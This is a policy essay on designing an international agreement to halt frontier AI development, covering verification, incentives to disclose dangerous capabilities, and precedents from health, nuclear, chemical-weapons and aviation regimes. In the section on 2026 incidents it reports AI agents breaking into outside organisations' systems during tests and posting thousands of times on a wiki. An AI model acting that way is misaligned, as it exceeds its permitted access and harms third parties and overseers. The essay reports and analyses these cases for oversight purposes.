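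The measurements may also be biased. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in the human completion times could lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. If only the later measurement were inflated, the 13-fold growth would shrink to about ninefold, or fivefold at worst. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, but METR's researchers still think the problem is getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

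Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart exaggerates what AI can do in real work, and that task lengths in OpenAI's own research grew far more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its own staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Task length also does not measure danger, so the 13-fold figure does not mean 13 times the risk.

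Even so, 15 months would be too long, because a rival six months behind could catch up in less than half that time, whatever the exact rate of progress.

The delay over Iran was a choice, however, and an AI agreement could set deadlines. Scher and colleagues would give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by only about 3% in five days. But their proposed article on disputes sets no deadline for the Executive Council's own decision, and the delay over Iran came from the Board's decisions.

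### Whether "not able to verify" could trigger a halt

The Board may report a state when inspectors cannot verify that it has diverted nothing. An AI agreement could use the same ground to avoid waiting for proof of a violation, but its drafters would have to specify what inspectors must verify.

If inspectors had to verify that a dangerous capability was absent, nearly every new frontier model might soon fail. A rule about chips would be narrower. Inspectors would know which data centres they had not entered and which records were missing, so they could order the owner to keep the unverified chips idle until it cooperated. If the order were a mistake, the owner would lose some computing time but could end the order by producing the records.

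Someone must still decide how much doubt to accept, which Daley argues is a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

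Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a violator could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents assumed it would be easy, supporters assumed it would be hard, and the science did not settle which assumption should decide policy. Daley expects the same argument over what size of undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how reliably and quickly they must detect it.

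Daley also describes a vicious circle. Inspections reveal secrets, so governments restrict them. The restrictions leave doubt, which domestic opponents use to demand more intrusive inspections. The agreement he has in mind would mainly warn each side of the other's large training runs. If the agreement also provided for a halt, the circle would be more dangerous, because a government could demand access that its rival cannot safely give and then declare itself unable to verify.

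The trigger would be safer if the parties agreed in advance what evidence would be enough, such as tamper-evident chip logs, an up-to-date register and entry to a suspected site within 24 hours. A state that supplied all of it would pass, however much doubt its rival claimed to feel, while withholding any of it would breach a duty of conduct.

Experts could help by testing beforehand what each method detects and what secrets it reveals. For the nuclear test ban, an international group of scientists spent two decades on such work, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. The parties would also have to accept that some cheating could go undetected. In the million-chip example, a register that is 99% complete leaves enough unregistered chips for a forbidden run every three days. The parties would need either a much more accurate count or another way to detect what those chips were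 being used for.

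## Whether the party that made the hazard will report it

A chip register is only as complete as its declarations, and most of what is known about a new model comes from the company that trained it. A deciding body needs this information both to declare a hazard and to find a violation. But a developer that reports a dangerous capability may trigger a halt to its own work, which it might have avoided by keeping quiet.

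### When disclosure pays

Suppose a developer discovers that its model has crossed a capability threshold. Let H be what a halt would cost the developer, q the probability that someone finds out if it conceals the result, and F the penalty for concealment. If it discloses, it loses H. If it conceals, it loses nothing unless someone finds out, in which case it has to halt anyway and pay the penalty too. The expected cost of concealment is q × (H + F), so disclosure pays when

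F ≥ H(1 − q) / q

If q is 0.2, the penalty must be at least four times H. If a halt cost a company $5 billion, the penalty would have to be at least $20 billion. Some companies would go bankrupt before paying it, and a government might refuse to impose it on its leading developer. If the source party is a state that can veto sanctions, F may be close to zero. The agreement would then have to lower H or raise q.

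A field-wide halt lowers H because rivals stop too. Suppose a halt costs the developer 10 in idle staff and delayed sales, and another 30 if its rivals overtake it in the meantime. H is then 40 if the developer halts alone and is overtaken, and 10 if every developer halts.

| Chance of discovery (q) | Penalty needed | If it halts alone (H = 40) | If everyone halts (H = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | H | 40 | 10 |
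| 20% | 4H | 160 | 40 |
| 10% | 9H | 360 | 90 |
| 5% | 19H | 760 | 190 |

Under a field-wide halt, a developer also gains less from concealment, because a rival may report the same capability and stop everyone. If the chance of that is r, independent of q, the penalty only has to be H(1 − q)(1 − r)/q. With q at 0.2 and r at 0.5, the penalty falls from 4H to 2H. A developer that values its own safety might need no penalty. In the earlier example of five developers, each lost 10 and gained 20 from a common halt, so any of them would gain by reporting if it trusted the others to stop.

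The inequality covers only reporting a hazard or concealing it, but a developer can also be slow to report. If it spends a month checking a result, it gets another month of training, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the checks were necessary.

### Why a developer may prefer not to test

A developer can avoid a penalty for concealment by not testing, because it then has no result to conceal. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of revealing a dangerous capability, the developer loses H = 40 if the capability comes to light, and someone else would discover it with probability q = 0.2 if the developer never tested. The developer's expected loss is 4 if it tests and intends to disclose the result, but 0.8 if it never tests, so not testing reduces its expected loss by 3.2.

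A separate duty to test can remove this advantage with a fairly small penalty, because inspectors can ask for dated evaluation records. If they would notice a missing test 80% of the time, a penalty of 4 for skipping it is enough, compared with 160 for concealment. But a developer might then run a weak test that it expects the model to fail, so the agreement would have to specify how hard the testers must try, including how much computing power and which tools they give the model.

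A company that searches for past incidents might similarly seem less safe than one that never looks and so has no incidents to report. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour, and has informed over 100 organisations of incidents.

### What happened to countries that reported outbreaks

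The IHR require governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing a possible emergency. Governments have long had reason to fear how other countries will respond. In a 2000 study in the WHO's *Bulletin*, Richard Cash and Vasant Narasimhan examined the 1991 cholera epidemic in Peru and the 1994 plague outbreak in India. Both countries lost heavily in trade and tourism. Cash and Narasimhan concluded that developing countries often gain little from reporting an outbreak and bear disproportionate economic costs.

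WHO advice offers limited protection. During the West African Ebola epidemic, countries imposed travel restrictions beyond those the WHO recommended. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, several governments suspended flights to Mexico, and some banned pork imports although people could not catch the virus from properly cooked pork.

The best-known recent case is Omicron, a variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. South African scientists announced it on 25 November 2021, within days of noticing unusual test results, and Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five nearby countries the same day. The WHO counted 56 countries with travel measures against the variant by 28 November, and advised against blanket bans on 30 November. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing.

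Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before the announcement. Britain took the last southern African countries off its travel "red list" on 15 December, and the United States lifted its restrictions on 31 December. South Africa reported quickly but still bore much of H, largely because other governments learned of the variant there before they learned of it elsewhere.

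South Africa may have reported the variant anyway partly because secrecy was unlikely to work. Laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had also sequenced it that month, which put q close to 1. An AI capability, by contrast, may exist only on its developer's servers, where outsiders are less likely to discover it. The South African case also doesn't show how often fear of restrictions keeps governments quiet, because nobody can count the outbreaks that governments successfully conceal.

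### How Romania and Libya fared

One case from the nuclear record seems more encouraging. After the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's new government asked the IAEA to investigate what his regime had done. Inspectors learned that scientists had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The IAEA's Board of Governors found non-compliance in 1992, but it reported the case to the Security Council for information only, and Romania faced no sanctions.

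Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its secret nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In March 2004 the Board found it in non-compliance, praised its cooperation, and again reported the matter for information only. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

Romania and Libya both disclosed their secret nuclear work when they had relatively little to lose. Romania's new leaders had no use for the old regime's experiments, and Libya was still far from a weapon. Libya was also less likely to keep its secret after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to it in October 2003. Neither case shows that leniency would persuade a government to reveal a valuable programme that nobody suspected.

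What happened to Libya later may discourage other governments from disclosing their own programs. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had decided to disarm. North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a way to weaken Libya before attacking it. NATO intervened over Gaddafi's treatment of civilians during an uprising, so the episode does not show the deal was a trick. But a government thinking of revealing a military AI project would also have to consider what its rivals might do years later, when its own deal no longer protects it.

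### How quickly AI companies disclosed incidents in 2026

Several AI companies had to decide in 2026 whether to report that their models had entered other people's computer systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs one case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the company's own dates for its incidents, and Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) covers Google.

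| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | Agency emailed on 10 September |
| Anthropic's models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Notices sent on 27 July, account published on 30 July |
| Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies | May | Unknown | Google confirms it publicly on 18 September |

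OpenAI emailed the Australian agency at least four weeks after its security team documented the breach, and about twelve weeks after the event. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He said it had learned that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information.

Anthropic started looking for incidents of its own after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found three within two days. It published its account within a week of discovery, but by then the earliest incident was about three months old. An earlier search could presumably have found that one much sooner.

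In Google's case, Irregular, the outside evaluator that ran the tests, told the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. It said it had informed the three companies, but it is not known when. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safeguards had worked as intended and the model had stopped by itself.

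But other developers could learn from a report. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular's tests also led to breaches at the three other companies. If one developer had noticed the fault in April and reported it, the others could have checked their own tests.

OpenAI published six more incidents on 16 September, most of them less serious. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May as the discovery date for three of them, so OpenAI had known about those for 114 days. One incident happened in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

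The people affected were bad at detecting these incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Kwon accepted that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Outside researchers did better, finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). But those researchers had public traces to study, and a dangerous capability found in an internal test may leave no such traces, so q is probably lower for the facts most needed for a hazard declaration.

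No agreement obliged these companies to halt after an incident. They mainly risked embarrassment and legal trouble, yet disclosure often took weeks or months. If a report could stop a training run, they would have a stronger reason to delay it. But companies evidently respond to more than the chance of getting caught, since OpenAI told Australia about a breach that it could perhaps have kept secret, although it did so only days after the wiki episode had become public.

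The response to OpenAI's email could discourage the next company from reporting a hazard. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", and his government set up a taskforce that will consider whether anyone committed a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Much of the anger was about the delay, so a prompt report might have angered people less, but an inquiry into the breach would probably still have followed.

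The Australian government also handled the report badly. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. In the meantime, Information Age reports, the agency's head of cybersecurity told a ministerial office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Under the IHR, every state keeps a contact point that the WHO can reach at any hour. An AI agreement would need something similar, and probably a duty to pass reports on, because the first government to receive a report may also want to keep it quiet.

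### Reporting without blame

Aviation has the best-established system for learning from failures without punishing those who report them. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for accident investigations under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Investigations are meant only to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The state where an accident happens normally leads the inquiry, and the states that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. Courts and regulators must conduct any proceedings about blame separately. They can obtain protected records, such as cockpit recordings, only if the competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

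Suppose a developer that discloses a hazard loses 10 from the halt and another 5 from lawsuits and fines. With q at 0.2, the inequality requires a penalty of 60 for concealment. A no-blame rule that removed the 5 would reduce the required penalty to 40, but the developer would still have to halt. Aviation also separates blame from the decision to halt. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, while the accident investigations were still in progress.

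An airliner crash is almost impossible to hide. In the United States, pilots and others can report less visible safety incidents to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days. This system is a better model than crash reporting for AI test results, because outsiders rarely see them.

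The EU has already adopted part of this approach. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that reporting a serious incident under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Not treating a report as an admission removes one legal risk, but regulators could still fine a company under the AI Act based on the facts it reports.

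The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident. A five-day limit counted from 12 August would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach 24 days earlier than it did. But it would not have required the company to search its records, and a company that searches less will find fewer incidents to report. Reports go to the authorities, not the public, and the wiki episode does not clearly fit any of the code's categories. A test that reveals a dangerous capability may not count as an incident.

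OpenAI's voluntary framework covers some of the events that fall outside the EU code. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI sets no deadline for complex cases, including those that may require it to notify an outside party. The Medicare breach would probably have been a complex case.

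Even a legal deadline may have little effect if nobody enforces it. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, must also report its data breaches to Australia's privacy regulator. Auditors found that it sent 117 of its 165 notifications 50 or more days after becoming aware of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Fifty days is longer than OpenAI is known to have taken to report the Medicare breach after documenting it.

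Under the Montreal Protocol, a state that cannot comply despite its best efforts can report this to the treaty's secretariat and explain why. A committee of ten parties then looks for an amicable solution. On its advice, the full membership can arrange help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's privileges under the treaty. In 1995 Russia and four other eastern European countries warned that they might miss the 1996 deadline for phasing out several ozone-depleting substances. Russia received a new timetable and international money to meet it, and the parties restricted its exports of the substances.

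This procedure suits a party that wants to comply and needs time or money. A government whose developers could not yet protect model weights to the agreed standard might use it to get technical help and a later deadline. The procedure does not help with a party that benefits from secrecy. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned refrigerant and foam-making gas, had been rising for several years although no country had reported new production. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. They relied on monitoring stations that measure gases in the air, but secret AI training leaves no comparable trace of what a model can do.

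### Insiders and outside evaluators

Employees could supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose 50 people know about a concealed test result, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

q = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The penalty needed to make disclosure the better choice is then only about 0.6H. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.2%, q falls to about 10% and the penalty rises to about 9.5H. In practice the chances are not independent, because one dismissal can frighten everyone. A company can also restrict a result to a few trusted people.

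California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and companies have their own rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) provides anonymous channels and prohibits retaliation for concerns raised in good faith. But in October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes one of them as saying former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but staff who believe his account may keep quiet even if it is wrong. A treaty could let employees report directly to the deciding body, so the employer would not decide what counts as a proper disclosure.

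Reporting by embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access to its systems, depends less on individual courage. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR may publish its assessments without the company's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

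This is much better than METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve before publication. It also reduces the advantage a developer gains by not testing, because evaluators with enough access can notice a missing test or run it themselves. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

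Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. But bank inspectors have legal powers and report to an authority that can act on what they find. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and no deciding body yet exists to receive its evidence. Funding is also unsettled, and an evaluator that depends on a developer's money may hesitate to publish findings that would stop the developer's work. Evaluators can also make mistakes. Irregular's tests were partly at fault when several companies' models reached the internet. Irregular told its clients about the problem, but the public learned of Google's case from a newspaper.

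### Whether leniency rewards recklessness

If developers escape punishment by reporting, a reckless one might take more risks and confess whenever something goes wrong. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell addressed this problem in a 1994 paper, "Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior". They proposed fining those who report roughly what they would have expected to pay if they had kept quiet.

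Suppose the fine for recklessly breaking a safety rule is 100 and the chance of discovery is 20%. A developer that conceals the violation expects to pay 20, so the agreement can set the fine for a reported violation at 20. This is an 80% discount, but it leaves the expected fine for recklessness unchanged. If a report also leads to a halt that costs the developer 10, reporting costs 30 in total, while concealment has an expected cost of 22, which is 20% of 110. Adding a penalty of 40 for discovered concealment raises the expected cost of concealment to 30 and removes its advantage. As before, the penalty is four times H, the cost of the halt.

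The calculation assumes that the parties know q and that money can deter the developer. Neither assumption is safe when a mistake could cause irreversible harm, because no fine paid afterwards would be large enough. Leniency should therefore cover a failure to prevent an accident more readily than a deliberate gamble. The American aviation system makes this distinction by excluding deliberate violations and crimes from its waiver. An AI agreement could also exclude developers that skipped a required test, so that no developer could avoid looking for a danger and then claim credit for reporting it.

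## Using a declaration and a finding together

An agreement can allow a halt on suspicion and still require proof before accusing anyone, if it treats these as separate decisions. In the two-step trigger, a technical body declares a hazard on a low standard of proof, which gives every covered developer a temporary duty to halt. A separate body can later find, on a higher standard, that a party concealed the hazard or did not halt.

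In terms of the two templates, the response Y in the declaration becomes the duty D in the finding:

- Condition X exists, therefore all covered parties must halt for a fixed time.
- Party P did not halt, or hid X, therefore party P must do Z.

Concealment happens before the declaration, so the agreement also needs a standing duty to report.

English courts work in a similar way. A judge can order a company to stop an activity before trial if there is a serious question to be tried and stopping seems fairer in the meantime. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt of court, even if it later wins the case. But the court must find beyond reasonable doubt that the company disobeyed.

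### The chemical weapons investigations

The nearest international precedent for separating the two questions comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. In April 2014, after repeated allegations of gas attacks in Syria's civil war, its Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission. The OPCW says the mission's task is to establish whether anyone used toxic chemicals as weapons, but not who did.

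In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify the attackers. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members gave the task to the organisation's own staff, who formed the Investigation and Identification Team. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) allows the new team to investigate an attack only if the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and the joint team has not already reported on it.

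| Place | Attack | Mission finds use or likely use | Team names those responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah | March 2017 | By June 2018 | April 2020 |
| Douma | April 2018 | March 2019 | January 2023 |
| Kafr Zeita | October 2016 | January 2022 | January 2026 |

The split helped in at least two ways. The official finding that an attack had taken place at Douma came almost four years before the one about who was responsible. A duty to act that depended only on the use of chemical weapons could have begun in 2019.

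The split may also have made access easier. Syria let the Fact-Finding Mission into Douma about two weeks after the attack, but refused to admit the identification team until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. This is only weak evidence that governments prefer inspectors who cannot accuse them, because Syria and Russia had said the mission's visit would prove the allegations false.

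Both OPCW investigations used the same standard of proof, "reasonable grounds" to believe something, so the OPCW is not a precedent for using two standards. The mission's findings also did not oblige anyone to act. Even the identification team cannot make a final finding of non-compliance or compel anyone to give it evidence, as the OPCW (2026) explains in its report on Kafr Zeita. When the team blamed Syria for the Douma attack, the Director-General said it was "up to the international community to take action" (OPCW (2023)).

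The members did act on the team's first report. The OPCW's Executive Council made demands of Syria in July 2020. In April 2021, more than four years after the attacks at Ltamenah, the full membership voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office. Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* notes that the organisation had never suspended a member's rights before.

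Attribution was slow partly because the evidence was old and Syria would not cooperate. The Kafr Zeita investigation of a single gas cylinder took 21 months. Experts simulated over 40,000 trajectories to test whether a helicopter had dropped the cylinder or someone had planted it. About 33 cases were open to the team in 2020. By January 2026 it had identified the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. An AI body would usually have an easier task, because it would know whose model was involved and would only have to establish what the developer had done.

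The 2018 decision met strong political opposition. Members passed it by 82 votes to 24, with Russia, China, India and Iran voting against. Russia argued that only the Security Council could attribute responsibility to a state, and Iran argued that the treaty gave the OPCW's staff no such power. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* describes how opponents then fought the budget for the work. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted 27 to 5 in favour of the budget, with 8 abstentions, one vote short of the required two-thirds of all 41 members. The full membership passed the budget the following month, after voting down three amendments from Russia and Iran.

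The Fact-Finding Mission faced the same hostility even though the investigations were separate. According to a United Nations meeting summary, Russia's representative accused the mission of "outright fudging" its conclusions. Attribution did not make Assad's government disclose its remaining weapons. In May 2026, OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets with help from the government that replaced Assad's.

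Part of the resistance came from adding attribution to a treaty already 21 years old. The founders of an AI agreement could write both powers into the original text, so that no party could later claim to have agreed only to the first. But some governments might then refuse to sign. China voted against the OPCW's new power, and an AI agreement without China would be much less useful.

### The EU's AI Act

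The AI Act comes closer to a two-step trigger through five of its articles, although it was not designed to halt training.

| Article | What has to be true | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | A high-risk AI system obeys the Act but still presents a risk | A national authority requires the operator to remove the risk |
| 83 | A high-risk system has a formal fault, such as a missing registration | The provider must correct it, or the authority restricts or withdraws the system |
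| 90 | A panel of scientists has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU | The panel alerts the AI Office, and the European Commission may investigate |
| 93 | An evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk | The Commission may request measures to reduce it |
| 101 | The provider intentionally or negligently broke a rule or ignored a requested measure | The Commission may fine the provider |

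Articles 82 and 83 treat danger and fault separately for AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 83* lists mostly paperwork failures, which an authority can act on without showing that anyone is at risk.

For general-purpose models, Articles 90, 93 and 101 set a rising standard of proof. The scientists need only a suspicion to raise an alert. The Commission needs a well-supported concern to request safety measures, and it must establish intent or negligence to impose a fine. A company that has broken no rule can therefore receive a request under Article 93, but ignoring the request is a violation.

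The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", which gives it wide discretion. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. According to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, outside experts may carry out the evaluation for the AI Office, and providers have procedural rights.

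The Act differs from a full two-step trigger. The Commission requests the measures and imposes the fines, so no separate body judges the violation, although the provider can go to court. A request binds only one provider, not the whole field. The European Commission explains that the rules apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company could therefore withdraw its model from Europe and keep training the next one in Texas.

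Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined at most €1.5 billion, which is less than a long halt might cost it.

Articles 90, 93 and 101 have applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 82 is of little use yet, because it applies only to systems that comply with the duties for high-risk AI, and the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 and August 2028. It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers against a general-purpose model. The Commission could hold a structured dialogue without announcing it.

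### Who declares, and who can block

One official can declare a hazard within days, as the WHO's Director-General did in May 2026, but the speed depends on who holds the post. A panel of scientists would bring wider knowledge, but may wait for more evidence if its members disagree. Scholefield and colleagues would give the decision to a network of AI safety institutes, which already employ people who test models. But those institutes belong to governments, and the American and Chinese ones would be judging their own countries' companies. A vote of governments would have the most political weight but probably take the longest.

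An agreement could combine speed with a check by letting the chair of a panel order a 14-day halt and requiring the whole panel to confirm it after it begins. A divided panel could then shorten the halt but not delay its start.

If any government can veto a declaration, the source party's government will be tempted to do so. The agreement could instead let a declaration stand unless governments vote to reject it. The Security Council adopted a similar rule in 2015 when it endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran. Any party to the deal could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto the continued suspension but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise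 them.

Washington and Beijing might accept a rule that lets them cancel a declaration only if both agree. Neither could then act alone to protect its own company, and a declaration that both considered absurd would not last.

### How much stops, and for how long

Halting only the model that crossed the threshold lets other developers keep working, but it also lets them catch up. A field-wide halt prevents this. Starting with one model and extending the halt to the whole field a week later would spare other developers in a false alarm, but it would also give them a week's notice to rush their largest training runs to completion.

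A halt also has to cover more than training, because a model that can automate AI research may drive rapid progress merely by running (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The declaration should therefore suspend the use of such models for AI research, though inspectors would find this much harder to check than a large training run.

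The declaration also cannot undo the crossing of the threshold. Barnett argues that a developer could not prove to other states that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett would rather prohibit training above a compute limit before anyone creates such a model. In a capability-based agreement, the same reasoning supports setting the threshold well below the level that the parties fear most, so that the model that triggers the halt is not yet catastrophic.

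Three months is a plausible first limit. The WHO uses it, and Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research as well. Governments will find those harder to agree on than a short stop. Research produces better methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett reports estimates of that reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so after 90 days a developer would need about 76% of the original compute at the slow rate and 36% at the fast one.

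The standard of proof could rise with each renewal. A 10% chance that the hazard is real might justify the first 90 days, while a second period might require 50%, because the body would have had time to run better tests. A developer could try to outlast the halt by obstructing those tests, so the agreement could keep the halt in place for any developer that refuses access, even if it ends for the others. Any halted developer should also be able to demand that a second evaluator repeat the test, but the halt would continue in the meantime.

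### What ends the halt

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, considers how an agreement to limit AI might end by comparing treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. Finke finds none that defines the success that would end it. Most have provisions for a party that wants to leave early.

Finke then grades seven possible arrangements on how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave to states, and whether earlier treaties support them.

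| Arrangement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ending condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
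| Conditions specified later | – | – | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgements, and some seem generous. Finke gives an absence of incidents "medium" for accuracy, but admits that a good record with restricted AI may be weak evidence of what would happen without the restrictions. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

Progress in safety scores highest on accuracy, but the parties would have to decide how to measure it. Finke describes a safeguard against misuse that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A halt that ended when the safeguard passed the first trial would have ended too early.

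Finke's recommendation does not require choosing a measure now. The limits would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could agree to extend the limits by two years or let them end. A state could leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a developer has built a frontier data centre.

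This plan is for a standing limit on compute that begins when the treaty does, so its five years would be far too long for a halt declared on a 10% suspicion. But the same structure would work over 90 days. Within the first month, once it knows what the hazard is, the body could publish the conditions for ending the halt, which would expire after 90 days unless the parties renewed it. Expiry by default makes the halt easier to accept, but it favours any government that wants to resume, since that government only has to withhold its agreement. The reversed vote would help here too, because the body could renew the halt once unless governments rejected the renewal.

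Because the notice period is four months and the halt lasts only three, a government that gave notice on the day of the declaration would remain bound throughout the first halt.

### One report under three agreements

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have joined an agreement. On day 0 an evaluator working inside Alder reports that its newest model may have crossed the capability threshold. Alder's staff saw the same result 20 days earlier and told nobody outside the company.

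A body that can declare hazards needs a 10% probability to act and can halt all three developers for 90 days, while a body that can find violations must be 90% sure. Under both the finding alone and the two-step trigger, developers must report a suspected crossing within three days, and any developer that conceals one must stop training and admit inspectors. All numbers are illustrative.

| Day | New evidence | Declaration alone | Finding alone | Two-step trigger |
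|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An evaluator reports a possible crossing | No duty to stop yet | No duty to stop | No duty to stop yet |
| 2 | The body puts the chance of a crossing at 30% | All three must stop | Nobody must stop | All three must stop |
| 16 | A second evaluator raises it to 70% | The halt continues | Nobody must stop | The halt continues |
| 45 | Chip logs make it 95% certain that Cedar never stopped | No power to act against Cedar | Cedar has broken no rule | Finding against Cedar |
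| 60 | Records make it 95% certain that Alder hid the result | No power to act against Alder | Finding against Alder, which must stop | Finding against Alder |
| 92 | The first halt reaches its limit | It ends unless renewed | Alder stays stopped until it complies | It ends for Birch unless renewed, while Alder and Cedar stay stopped until they comply |

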